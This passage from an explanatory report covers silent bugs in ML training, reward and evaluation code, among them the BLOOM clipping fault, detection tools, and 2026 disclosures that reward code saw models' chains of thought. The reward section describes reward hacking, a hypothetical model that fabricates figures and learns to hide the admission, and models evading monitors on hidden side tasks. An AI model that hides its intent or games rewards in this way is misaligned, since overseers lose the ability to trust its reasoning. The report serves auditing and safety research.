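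In 2026 the developers of DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs, fixed another accumulation error. The GPUs average their gradients before each update, but the code did this too early and left out the last small batch. The resulting bias, as a share of the gradient for the step, was

(number of GPUs − 1) / number of GPUs × 1 / number of small batches.

With eight GPUs and four small batches, that is 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22%. Users noticed because loss curves drifted apart between settings that should have been equivalent. One of those curves alone would not have revealed the error.

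### Weaker learning

A neural network has so many weights that its loss can often fall even if some of them, or much of the data, contribute nothing. In the *Plumbline* case mentioned earlier, most of the sampled weights did not change, yet the loss looked normal.

In *Training with Confidence*, a paper on silent training errors and a tool for catching them, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced a similar fault in data handling. The Transformers code that prepared inputs for Pixtral, a model that reads images and text, returned only the first item of every batch. With batches of eight, the model would still have learned something, but from only an eighth of its data.

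The optimizer, the part of the code that turns gradients into weight changes, can hide an error too. In one setup, DeepSpeed divided all gradients by 65,536 to undo a multiplication that had never taken place, as the developers explain in DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0*. One might expect such a division to stop the learning completely. But Adam, the most common family of optimizers for language models, rescales gradients by their own recent size:

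step = learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε).

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Dividing every gradient by 65,536 shrinks *m* and √*v* equally, so the step hardly changes until they are about as small as ε. For a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 before the division, Adam would still take 94% of the intended step. At 0.001 it would take 60%, and at 0.0001 only 13%. The loss would still go down while some weights learned almost normally and others nearly stopped learning.

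Bugs that weaken training are a particular danger for negative findings. Suppose a team reports that a model's hidden dangerous behavior survived further safety training. If a bug kept that training from updating half of the layers, the behavior may have survived only because of the bug. The loss on the safety data would have fallen with or without it.

### Leaked answers

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so the code has to pair each input token with the token that follows it. For the sentence "The cat sat down", the inputs are "The", "cat" and "sat", and the targets are "cat", "sat" and "down". If the programmer forgets to shift the targets by one position, the targets are also "The", "cat" and "sat", and the model only has to copy its input.

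Copying the current token is much easier than predicting the next one, so the loss falls faster than in a correct run and ends up close to zero. Researchers who judge a run by its falling loss would consider this one excellent. The loss on text held out of training is also low if the same function computes it, because copying works on new text too. The fault becomes obvious when the model generates text, because it just repeats the last token.

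Smaller leaks are harder to see. If the answer is visible at one position in twenty, the final loss might be only 5% too low, and a team could credit this to better data. A direct test is to change the token the model is supposed to predict and run the model again. The probabilities for that position must stay exactly the same, since a correct program predicts the token without access to the answer.

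### Damage outside the loss

Some errors affect a property of the model that the loss does not depend on. *torchtest2* describes a bug of this kind in GCViT, an image classifier in timm, a popular collection of vision models. The bug made the prediction for one image depend on which other images were in the same batch, but it did not show up in the loss or accuracy curves. The code had to match each image's summary with several windows of that image. The windows were grouped by image, with all those of image 0 first, but the code repeated the summaries in rotation (image 0, image 1, image 0, image 1), so some windows got another image's summary. Running an image alone and then in a batch of four changed its output scores by up to 0.01, compared with an average score magnitude of 0.21. A one-word correction reduced the difference to 0.0000003.

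In a safety evaluation, a fault like this would make a model's answer to one prompt depend on the other prompts run alongside it.

The best-known case of damage that doesn't show up in the loss is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained in 2022. A single copy occupied 48 GPUs, according to BigScience, and the run used 384. The engineers divided up the work partly by cutting most layers into four slices and putting each slice on a different GPU, according to *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's technical notes for the run.

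The layer norms, which keep the activations at a reasonable scale, were too small to be worth splitting across the four GPUs, so each GPU kept a complete copy. The copies started identical and should have received identical updates, so they should have stayed identical throughout the run.

BLOOM's code also used gradient clipping, which guards against sudden large updates. Clipping computes the gradient's overall length, called the gradient norm, and if this exceeds a limit, here 1, shrinks the whole gradient to that length. When the code computes the gradient norm, it must skip three of the four copies of each layer norm so that each layer norm counts once, but it must shrink the gradients of all four copies. In the new DeepSpeed optimizer that BLOOM used, the instruction to skip copies was in the wrong branch of the code, so only the first GPU clipped its layer-norm gradients. If the gradient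 norm was 2, the first GPU halved those gradients while the other three left them unchanged, and the copies diverged from one another.

Nobody noticed the fault for 10 days. The loss looked normal, presumably because each quarter of the network was learning alongside its own version of the layer norms. The fault would have caused trouble when BigScience merged the quarters into one model, which can hold only one version. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues write that the developers were lucky to find it before then, while investigating a different error.

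To estimate the harm, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the same bug while training a small language model on program code. They again cut each layer into four slices, then measured how much the loss rose when they merged the weights.

| Training steps | Data | Rise in loss | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | validation | 1.14% | 1.43% |
| 2,000 | test | 2.74% | 3.30% |
| 4,000 | validation | 3.05% | 3.36% |
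| 4,000 | test | 4.67% | 4.79% |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing between. The damage grew between the two measurements, which is consistent with copies drifting further apart over time. But the experiment covered only one small model at two points in training, and at 2,000 steps the results on the two datasets already differ by more than a factor of two. The experiment supports the claim that merging does harm, but it can't be used to calculate the harm to a model of BLOOM's size after months of training.

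Jiang, Zhou and colleagues give differing accounts of the repair time. In one passage, they write that diagnosing and resolving the problem took 12 days. In another, they write that detecting it took 10 days, and that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more. In slides for a talk about the work, they give 10 days to notice the problem and four to diagnose and fix it. BigScience's records support the slides, at least for the first repair. Training began on 11 March 2022, and the developers discussed a workaround on 24 and 25 March, 13 and 14 days later. The nine-day figure probably includes later work to bring the copies back together.

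The first version of that workaround also had a silent error. It was meant to average the four copies each time the model ran, by adding them up and dividing by four. *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022) explains that the addition overwrote the stored weights with the sum. A weight of 1 would have become 4 after one pass and 16 after the next. The developers found the mistake within a day because their test of resuming a run from a saved file crashed. The permanent fix appears to be in a larger DeepSpeed change, whose list of edits includes "Also clip all tp rank parameters".

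### Where silent training errors come from

BLOOM is one of 88 silent training errors with known causes that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected. Seventy came from the public issue trackers of software libraries, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. They sorted the errors by location:

| Location of the cause | Share of the 88 errors |
|---|---|
| User code | 32% |
| Training framework | 32% |
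| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

On these figures, a team that perfectly reviewed all its own code would have removed about a third of the causes. The rest were in software and equipment from others.

Like the earlier counts based on bug reports, these percentages don't show how often training runs go wrong. Far more people can discover an error in a popular framework than in one team's private script, so errors in user code may well be underrepresented. The collection also includes problems that aren't silent implementation errors in the strict sense, such as failing hardware and methodological flaws such as an unsuitable loss function.

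### What a loss curve does show

A loss curve that stays flat, climbs or turns into "not a number" is good evidence that something is wrong, although the cause may be a badly chosen learning rate rather than a bug. A falling curve shows that gradients reach at least some of the weights and that the updates reduce the computed loss. If the loss on held-out text falls too, the model has learned some pattern that carries over to new examples. This rules out a completely broken run, but both losses would still fall with any of the errors described above.

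Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors and tested whether automatic monitors could detect them from the loss, accuracy and gradient norm. The monitors looked for spikes, stalled trends and statistical anomalies. An alarm counted only if the corrected version of the same program did not also trigger it. Together, the monitors caught two of the 20 errors, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely.

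The gradient norm is a popular second check, but the code that computes it can also be wrong. In one DeepSpeed setup that moved gradients to main memory, the program kept only the gradients of the first small batch, so the norm came out too small. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had pointed this out in a comment on the change that introduced the bug.

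Researchers have been slow to change how they monitor training. Jiang and Huang's March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, still described the usual monitoring as coarse, noisy and only periodic.

### Checks that take minutes

Several cheap checks can find errors before a long run begins. The quickest is to look at the loss before the first update. An untrained language model has no reason to prefer any token, so it should give each one a probability of about 1/*V*, where *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The loss should therefore start near

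−ln(1/*V*) = ln *V*.

An untrained language model's cross-entropy loss should start near the natural log of its vocabulary size, which is about 10.8 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 12.4 for BLOOM's 250,880. A starting loss of 40 suggests that the initial weights are too large or that the code sums the loss instead of averaging it.

This check is almost no help in telling whether the targets are right, because a model that gives every option equal probability has a loss of ln *V* on any targets, including unshifted ones. The check also gives some false alarms. The *torchtest2* study found widely used image models whose default settings made the initial loss two to six times ln *V*, because the untrained models were already overconfident. For fine-tuning, ln *V* is the wrong reference, since the model is already trained. Researchers can instead compare the starting loss with someone else's measurement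 for the same model on the same text.

The next check is to train repeatedly on one small batch. A working network should be able to memorise a few examples and bring the loss close to zero. If it can't, the learning rate may be zero or gradients from the loss may not be reaching the weights.

Many practitioners recommend this test, but it misses most planted errors. *torchtest2* put 17 kinds of error into 103 working models and counted the test as passed if the loss fell by at least 10% within 100 steps. The test caught 24% of the errors in these models and 22% in a further 191 models. It caught 89% of the errors that set the learning rate to zero and 98% of those that made the gradients NaN. It caught none of the 101 errors that stopped gradients from reaching the earlier layers, because the later layers could lower the loss by themselves. A stricter threshold might catch some of these,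 but the test would still rely on the loss, so it has the same weakness as the loss curve. For example, a model trained with leaked answers would pass sooner than a correct one.

Training on shuffled labels is a better test for leaks. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels, so that they are unrelated to the examples, and trains as usual. The training loss may still fall, because large networks can memorise random labels, so the researcher checks performance on held-out examples instead. If it is better than chance, the code is leaking label information to the model.

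A version of this test for language models uses text made of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Earlier tokens carry no information about later ones, so a correct program's average loss on fresh text of this kind cannot fall below ln *V*, which is about 10.8 for a vocabulary of *V* = 50,000 tokens. If the code fails to shift the targets, the model only has to predict a token it has already been given, and the loss would fall from 10.8 to nearly zero, a drop that good data could not explain.

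If the normal run does as badly as the shuffled one, the code may already be scrambling the labels, as in the earlier example of a program that shuffled inputs and labels independently. But the check finds only leaks that happen after the shuffling. An example that appears in both the training and test data will usually get a different label in each, which hides the duplication. The check also misses errors that merely weaken learning.

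Numerical gradient checks test whether the code computes the right slope. The researcher raises one weight by a tiny amount *h*, lowers it by the same amount, and compares

(loss at *w* + *h* − loss at *w* − *h*) / 2*h*

with the gradient that the program reports. For a loss of *w*² at *w* = 3, with *h* = 0.01, this gives (9.0601 − 8.9401) / 0.02 = 6. If a programmer wrote the gradient by hand and forgot the factor of 2, the program would report 3. Training with that gradient would still go downhill, just in steps half as long. In a network where only one layer has the wrong factor, that layer would learn at the wrong speed and the curve would look ordinary.

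PyTorch and similar libraries usually derive gradients automatically, so this check matters most for operations that somebody has written by hand, often for speed. One of 20 realistic bugs in the *torchtest2* study was a handwritten gradient that lacked a factor, and neither overfitting a batch nor monitoring the training caught it. Checking each weight takes two extra runs of the model, so researchers check a sample of weights or use a miniature copy of the model. They use high-precision arithmetic so that rounding does not swamp the difference. Both numbers come from the same loss, so if that loss is wrong, as in the accumulation error, the check will still pass as long as the program differentiates that loss correctly. The check also cannot detect later errors in handling the gradient, such as clipping it on only one GPU.

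The tool evaluated in *torchtest2* combines 18 checks of this type and usually finishes in about a second. On 191 models that were not used in its development, it detected 78% of the planted errors, against 48% for a program that monitored the training. But it could not detect 15 of the 18 real silent training errors mentioned earlier, which came from the collection that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues had used to test their own tool. The 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler faults, a training loop that never reset its gradients, and data-loading processes that all used the same random seed and so delivered identical examples. The planted errors, by contrast, were in the model, the loss or the optimizer's settings, which are the parts the tool inspects.

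Those 18 errors come disproportionately from large frameworks and distributed training, so the tool may well be able to detect a larger share of the errors in a small fine-tuning script. Even so, the 78% detection rate applies to only one part of the code, and a team whose code passes such a test has learned little about its data pipeline or how it splits work across GPUs.

### Checking invariants during training

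An invariant can also cover the code around the model, because it can refer to anything the program does. For BLOOM, comparing the four copies of each layer norm after every update would have caught the error. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and a large training program has thousands of possible rules.

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built, derives the rules automatically. It runs a few example programs believed to be correct and records which functions run, in what order, and how the weights change. It then fits templates to the recordings. For example, one template covers two values that should always be equal, and another covers an event that should always occur inside a certain function, such as a change in the weights during an optimizer step. Finally, it searches for the conditions under which each rule holds, and drops the rule if it finds none.

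TrainCheck needed its search for conditions to catch the BLOOM error. In the example recordings, pairs of weights on different GPUs differed 38 times as often as they matched, because most layers are split into slices that should differ. A purely statistical method would have rejected the rule that the weights must match. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers marked as unsplit, and a run on two GPUs was enough to find this. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug, clipping began in the second training step and the tool raised an alarm in the third. It can detect a difference of 0.00000001 in a single weight, which is far too small to affect the loss.

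Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report that TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 reproduced errors within one step of their taking effect, and also exposed six previously unknown bugs. It missed two reproduced errors because they lie outside what it records. In one, the number of training steps was miscalculated, so the run ended too early although every step was correct. The other corrupted the saved model file. Both could matter in a safety study, since the researchers would then test a model that was undertrained or was not the one they had trained.

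The tool's 18 out of 20 is probably somewhat inflated, because six of the errors came from the same collection that had guided its design, and the researchers chose suitable example programs for each library. The tool also raises false alarms. According to the slides, the false alarm rate was below 2% in tests on 63 training programs, and the typical slowdown was less than 11%. But in one real case of a model that would not learn, 48 of the tool's 100 alarms were false. Twenty-six of these were about a missing function called ReLU, which the example network used and the user's model did not. The developers could dismiss them quickly, and most of the 52 true alarms pointed to an optimizer that was never updating the model.

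Rules learned from examples also reproduce the examples' mistakes. If every example program averages its small batches incorrectly, the tool won't flag that behaviour. Even with correct examples, the tool would probably miss the accumulation error, because all the right functions still run in the right order.

### Comparing two implementations

A differential test compares a program with a second one that should give the same result, so it doesn't need a list of rules. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests training code that runs on many GPUs against a simpler version that runs on one. The single-GPU version may also contain bugs, but it has fewer places for them because it has no slices to cut, merge or keep synchronised.

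Both programs start with the same weights, receive the same data and run for one step. The test compares the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the network, as well as the final loss. A table of numbers in the simple program may be split across several GPUs in the other, so the user describes how the layers are split and the tool reassembles the pieces.

Even two correct programs will disagree slightly, because computers round their numbers and the programs add them up in different orders. Modern training makes this worse by using number formats that keep only two or three significant digits. Jiang, Fu and colleagues measure the disagreement between two tables *A* and *B* as

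relative error = size of (*A* − *B*) / size of *A*,

where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To find out how much of it is innocent, they run the simple program a second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error, and record how far the change grows on its way through each layer. A discrepancy well above that level points to a bug. To locate it, the tool feeds every part of both networks the same inputs, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next.

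The method detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training large language models. One of the known bugs made the program read the wrong entries in the table that turns tokens into numbers. In an ordinary run with this bug, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to move 3% away from the correct curve. Developers often ignore gaps of a few percent, and they could have seen this one only by comparing the loss with that of a correct run.

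A one-step test on a small model may miss a fault that appears only at full scale or when a rare condition arises later in training. It also won't find a mistake that both programs share, such as averaging the means of unequal batches. An easy check for this mistake in gradient accumulation is to process the same 100 tokens once as a single batch and once in two parts. The two gradients should match except for rounding.

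Teams without a second implementation can compare their code with its own earlier version. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government research centre, describes this routine in course slides on training language models. Its engineers maintain a modified copy of a public training library and had merged 46 updates from the original in seven weeks. After each update, they run 50 training steps with all randomness fixed, and they accept the update only if the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly match the previous values. If anything differs, they search for the change that caused it.

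This routine compares the loss with a known value digit by digit, which is a far more sensitive test than checking that the loss curve falls. But the known value comes from the team's own code, so if the targets had been misaligned from the beginning, the program would still pass after every update.

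## Reward code: when training optimises the wrong signal

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an accident at OpenAI in which a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The team was training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but after the change it began learning to write whatever people rated lowest. The team had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The text was still fluent English because another part of the training kept the model close to ordinary language. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished.

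The program never crashed, but anyone who read a sample of the output could tell something was wrong. A reward error is much harder to notice if it changes something nobody checks, such as how openly a model writes about its intentions. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed errors in 2026 that could have had this effect.

### From an episode to a change in the weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model through episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. Reward code scores a record of each episode. The record can include the task, the model's actions, its chain of thought and its final answer, and the programmer decides which of these the code reads. Some reward code compares the answer with a known solution. Other reward code sends the record to a second language model with grading instructions, or to a preference model, which estimates how much people would like the answer.

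In a simple version of the method, each episode then changes the weights by

learning rate × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the model's text.

Following this gradient makes the text more likely. An above-average reward therefore makes everything the model wrote in that episode, including the reasoning, more likely, and a below-average reward makes it less likely.

In a hypothetical example, a model has to complete a financial spreadsheet but can't find some of the figures. It makes two attempts, invents the same plausible figures in both and delivers identical files. In one attempt, the model admits in its chain of thought that it made the figures up, and in the other it doesn't mention this. Reward code that reads only the file gives both attempts 8 out of 10. Both scores equal the average, so neither attempt changes the weights.

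Now suppose that a programming error also passes the reasoning to the grader, which gives the candid attempt 4 and the other 8. The average is 6, so the update makes the candid reasoning less likely and the silent reasoning more likely. If training continues like this, the model will still invent figures but will stop admitting it in its reasoning. Its average reward will rise from 6 towards 8, so a researcher who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

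A team that finds a bug in its evaluation code can fix the bug and test the same model again. A bug in the reward code affects what the model learns, so the team may also have to repeat the training to undo the effect. Later models can inherit the effect, because developers sometimes train them on text that earlier models wrote.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Models trained by reinforcement learning often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI has argued that people can't realistically catch this by reading 10,000 lines of a model's code, and that reading its chain of thought is another way to catch it, because models often write there what they are about to do. But according to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, the same research found that if training penalises such reasoning strongly enough,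 models learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

Reasoning text is better evidence if the reward never depended on it. In that case, an investigator who reads 1,000 chains of thought and finds no plan to deceive has some evidence that the model is honest. If training rewarded the model for leaving such plans out, the investigator would find none whether the model was honest or deceptive.

In a note added to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. This statement helps classify what happened next because it shows what the code was supposed to do.

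### The error at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

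Anthropic already had checks on its training tasks. Before training, it looked for rewards that a model could exploit or that didn't match the instructions, and it found and fixed numerous problems. During training, it monitored the episodes for bad behaviour. It tested this monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, much as one would use planted errors, and about 90% of them triggered a serious alarm. A revision of the report three days later specified that this test covered one key component of the monitoring, not the whole system. As the company describes them, the checks covered what the model did and what the reward encouraged, not which text reached the reward code. They could therefore miss an episode in which the model behaved well but the reward code received its private reasoning.

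Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to work something out without writing it down and to keep a secret while reasoning at length. In one test of secret-keeping, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But the error is a poor explanation for that rise, because the model's immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error.

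Anthropic concluded that this and other errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk for a model of this ability, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The strongest criticism came from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier one had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that after finding the earlier error, Anthropic should have changed its process at least enough to prevent the same kind of exposure from recurring.

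Redwood also mentions an older case, in which the training of Claude Opus 4 exposed chains of thought to grading. It attributes this to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid the practice. If so, this was not an implementation error, because the code did not depart from any settled intention.

Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's risk report relies little on chains of thought, and Redwood thinks the company takes more care over the more important parts of its safety plan. Anthropic itself writes that it has little confidence that any leading model can describe its own reasoning completely. The criticism is mainly about the future. If a company can't reliably keep one input out of its reward code, outsiders have less reason to trust that it kept its safety tests out of training.

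### Whether the exposed reasoning mattered

A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* agreed that the process was inadequate but doubted that the error had any effect. The commenter argued that the affected tasks had checkable outcomes. If the reward depends on whether the model completed an office task, the model's reasoning shouldn't matter. Training against the chain of thought would then have happened only in tasks where reasoning is relevant to the grade, such as those that teach a model not to lie.

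Another commenter answered that a grading model's instructions could easily include parts of the developer's general rules for good behaviour. A grader given these rules would mark down a stated plan to misbehave. Even a grader told to consider only task completion might do the same if it read that the model intended to cheat. Another reply asked why anyone should assume that these tasks used no grading model.

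Anthropic's report states that the code showed the reasoning to preference models "in some cases", so the objection can't hold for every affected episode. It may well hold for many, since a program that compares one number in a fixed place with the correct answer will ignore any reasoning it receives. But a simple program that searched the whole record for the correct number could reward a model that mentioned the number in its reasoning and then gave a different answer.

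Later models offer some indirect evidence about the error's effects. According to another commenter, it affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, reports a figure of roughly 0.1%. The two models were about equally good at completing hidden tasks unnoticed, which suggests that the exposure had little effect on that ability. The commenter also noted that Opus 4.8 had less control over the content of its reasoning than other recent Claude models, as expected if the exposure had mattered. The models differ in other ways too, so neither comparison isolates the error.

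Correct reward code would not have removed all pressure on the reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained models on toy tasks and penalised them for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output, and the models also stopped mentioning it in their chains of thought. One of the Redwood post's authors guesses that Anthropic's training has in effect discouraged open reasoning substantially, mainly through routes like this one and only to a small extent through the accidents. That would be a validation problem, which fixing the bug would not solve.

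### Further disclosures

The problem recurred in models that Anthropic released after the April report. Besides the 0.1% for Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported accidental supervision of reasoning in "a small fraction of episodes". The July account of training evidence for Claude Opus 5 mentions no such error, but Anthropic does not state that it checked and found none.

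A Redwood Research post had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders were shown this reasoning, ran it on past training and found that its graders had also seen chains of thought. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. These details come from Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own account.

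OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm. Its graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and a score for how much a monitor can learn from the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident, but the amounts of training it tried didn't change them. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

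Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose that a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all trajectories with a distorted reward would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

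or about one in 67,000. That is far too few to shift an average, but the model might still learn to stop making such statements, and researchers would lose the evidence they most wanted to see.

The reviewer gives this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, and argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training might exceed the amount used in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. With the correct product, the training run would have to be ten times larger for the same argument to work. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it may have, the distorted trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens. The concern is still valid after the correction, but weaker. OpenAI treats the size of the run as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't take the calculation much further.

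### How many episodes to read

The most direct check is to read exactly what the reward code receives. Redwood suggests that 100 random samples would probably have exposed the 8% error. If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 100, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. For small *p*, it reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

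| Share of episodes affected | Example | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | 29,956 |

By the same rule, a team that audits 100 random episodes and finds no fault can conclude with 95% confidence that the fault affects less than about 3% of episodes, but not that it is absent.

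The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight, and Redwood attaches this condition to its own estimate. A reader who overlooked the fault half the time would still have a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of catching the 8% error. But a reader who didn't know that the reasoning was supposed to be missing would probably never report it, however many episodes the sample contained.

Auditors also have to sample from the whole run. The errors in Mythos Preview's training were confined to three areas, so an audit of programming tasks alone would have missed them. The earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training, a period that Redwood suggests auditors might check especially closely.

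Choosing episodes by task type can be far more efficient than choosing them at random. If a group of tasks shares a piece of reward code that always passes on the reasoning, a single episode from that group reveals the fault, even if the group makes up only 0.01% of training. A developer with 500 separate pieces of reward code could catch every such consistent fault by reading one episode for each piece, which means reading 500 episodes instead of 30,000. Faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as when an answer exceeds a length limit, would still need a larger sample.

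### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also describes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes a finished episode, changes the chain of thought, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the reward code again. If the reward code ignores reasoning, then

reward(task, old reasoning, output) = reward(task, new reasoning, output).

Any ordinary program that checks answers should satisfy this invariant exactly, so a single changed reward reveals a fault.

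A grading model may give the same text different scores, so the tester must first measure that variation by grading unchanged episodes twice. Suppose individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and seeing the reasoning lowers the average by 0.1 points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. About 800 pairs of scores would reduce the standard error to 0.05, half the size of the effect. A program can easily process that many, though it would be a lot for a person to read.

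The choice of replacement text matters more than the number of pairs. If the test swaps one routine paragraph about spreadsheet columns for another, the reward won't change even if the grader penalises confessions, because neither paragraph contains one. A better test inserts a sentence likely to affect the score, such as a plan to invent the missing figures. Running this test on the three areas that Anthropic named would show which graders' scores changed in response to such plans, and so how far the commenter's objection holds.

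OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without access to the reasoning was a version of this test. According to Redwood Research, the two kinds of grader agreed about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. But if those slight differences in wording changed 3% of the verdicts, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1%. Averaging over ordinary episodes is also a poor way to detect a reaction to rare confessions, so the inserted sentence is useful.

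An unchanged reward shows only that the tested reasoning had no measurable influence. The code may still pass the reasoning to a grader that ignores it now but might not after an update. A tester can check for this by putting a unique nonsense word in the chain of thought and searching for it in everything the reward code receives. The search gives a yes-or-no answer with no grading noise, but it would miss reasoning that reached the grader in a summary that left out the word.

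### The cost of prevention

Redwood Research estimates that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the larger error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. It suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that all of them kept the reasoning out.

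A commenter on the same post called this kind of error a solved problem in software development. Engineers routinely write integration tests, which run several parts of a program together and block a release if the result is wrong. The nonsense-word check would work well as one, and a developer could require every new training task to pass it. Redwood acknowledges that there may be no representative set of episodes to audit before the first run, but a test on an invented episode doesn't need one.

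OpenAI's scan of its past training suggests that automatic detection is practical even for a large developer. But the low cost estimates apply to a fault that people already know to look for. Redwood lists other material that should not influence training, including tests of whether a model misbehaves when tempted. Each would need its own check, which someone would have to think of before the training run started.

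## Evaluation code: when the grader is wrong

After training, researchers test the model with an evaluation harness, which has its own graders. In TAU-bench Airline, for example, an agent helps a customer, played by a second language model, and changes flight bookings in a small database. Each attempt has six steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

| Step | What the harness does | How an error can enter |
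|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sends the model its instructions and the task | Part of the task is missing or wrongly formatted |
| Actions | Passes the model's commands to tools and returns the output | A broken tool looks like a failing model |
| End of episode | Detects that the attempt is over and starts the grader | The agent stops in a way the code doesn't recognise |
| Grading | Compares the answer or final database with a reference | The code reads the wrong text or uses a wrong reference |
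| Logging | Records actions, model calls and costs | The code counts a call twice or mixes in actions by the grader |
| Archive | Stores the record for later study or regrading | Newer grading code misreads an older file |

### Prompts and answer parsers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. One benchmark, BBQ, measures social bias through multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama 4 often discussed several options before choosing one, and the parser mistook this discussion for the final choice. Changing the parser to take the last valid answer in each reply raised the model's score from 76.7% to 93.0%.

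For a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, Gringras wrote a second set of evaluation code under more time pressure, and it contained two silent errors. One left the answer options, which the BBQ data file kept in a separate field, out of the prompt. No model could choose "unknown", so the recorded rate was 0% for every model, which made it look as if the frameworks had greatly increased bias.

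The other error was in the parser, which searched long replies for any single capital letter and accepted the pronoun "I" as an answer. Replies in one framework averaged 765 characters and replies in another were usually one letter, so the error affected them very differently. The gap between the frameworks was 48 percentage points before the fix and 15 after it. The test measured factual recall and served as a control, so no safety score depended on it. Gringras found both errors by reading raw prompts and replies. An analysis that recomputed the results under many assumptions had not detected the parser error.

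A similar parser distorted results on a cybersecurity benchmark examined in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). On 950 of 1,072 questions, one model gave an explanation or repeated the options instead of answering with a single letter. The parser took the first option letter it found as the answer, and the model scored 48 points below its peers.

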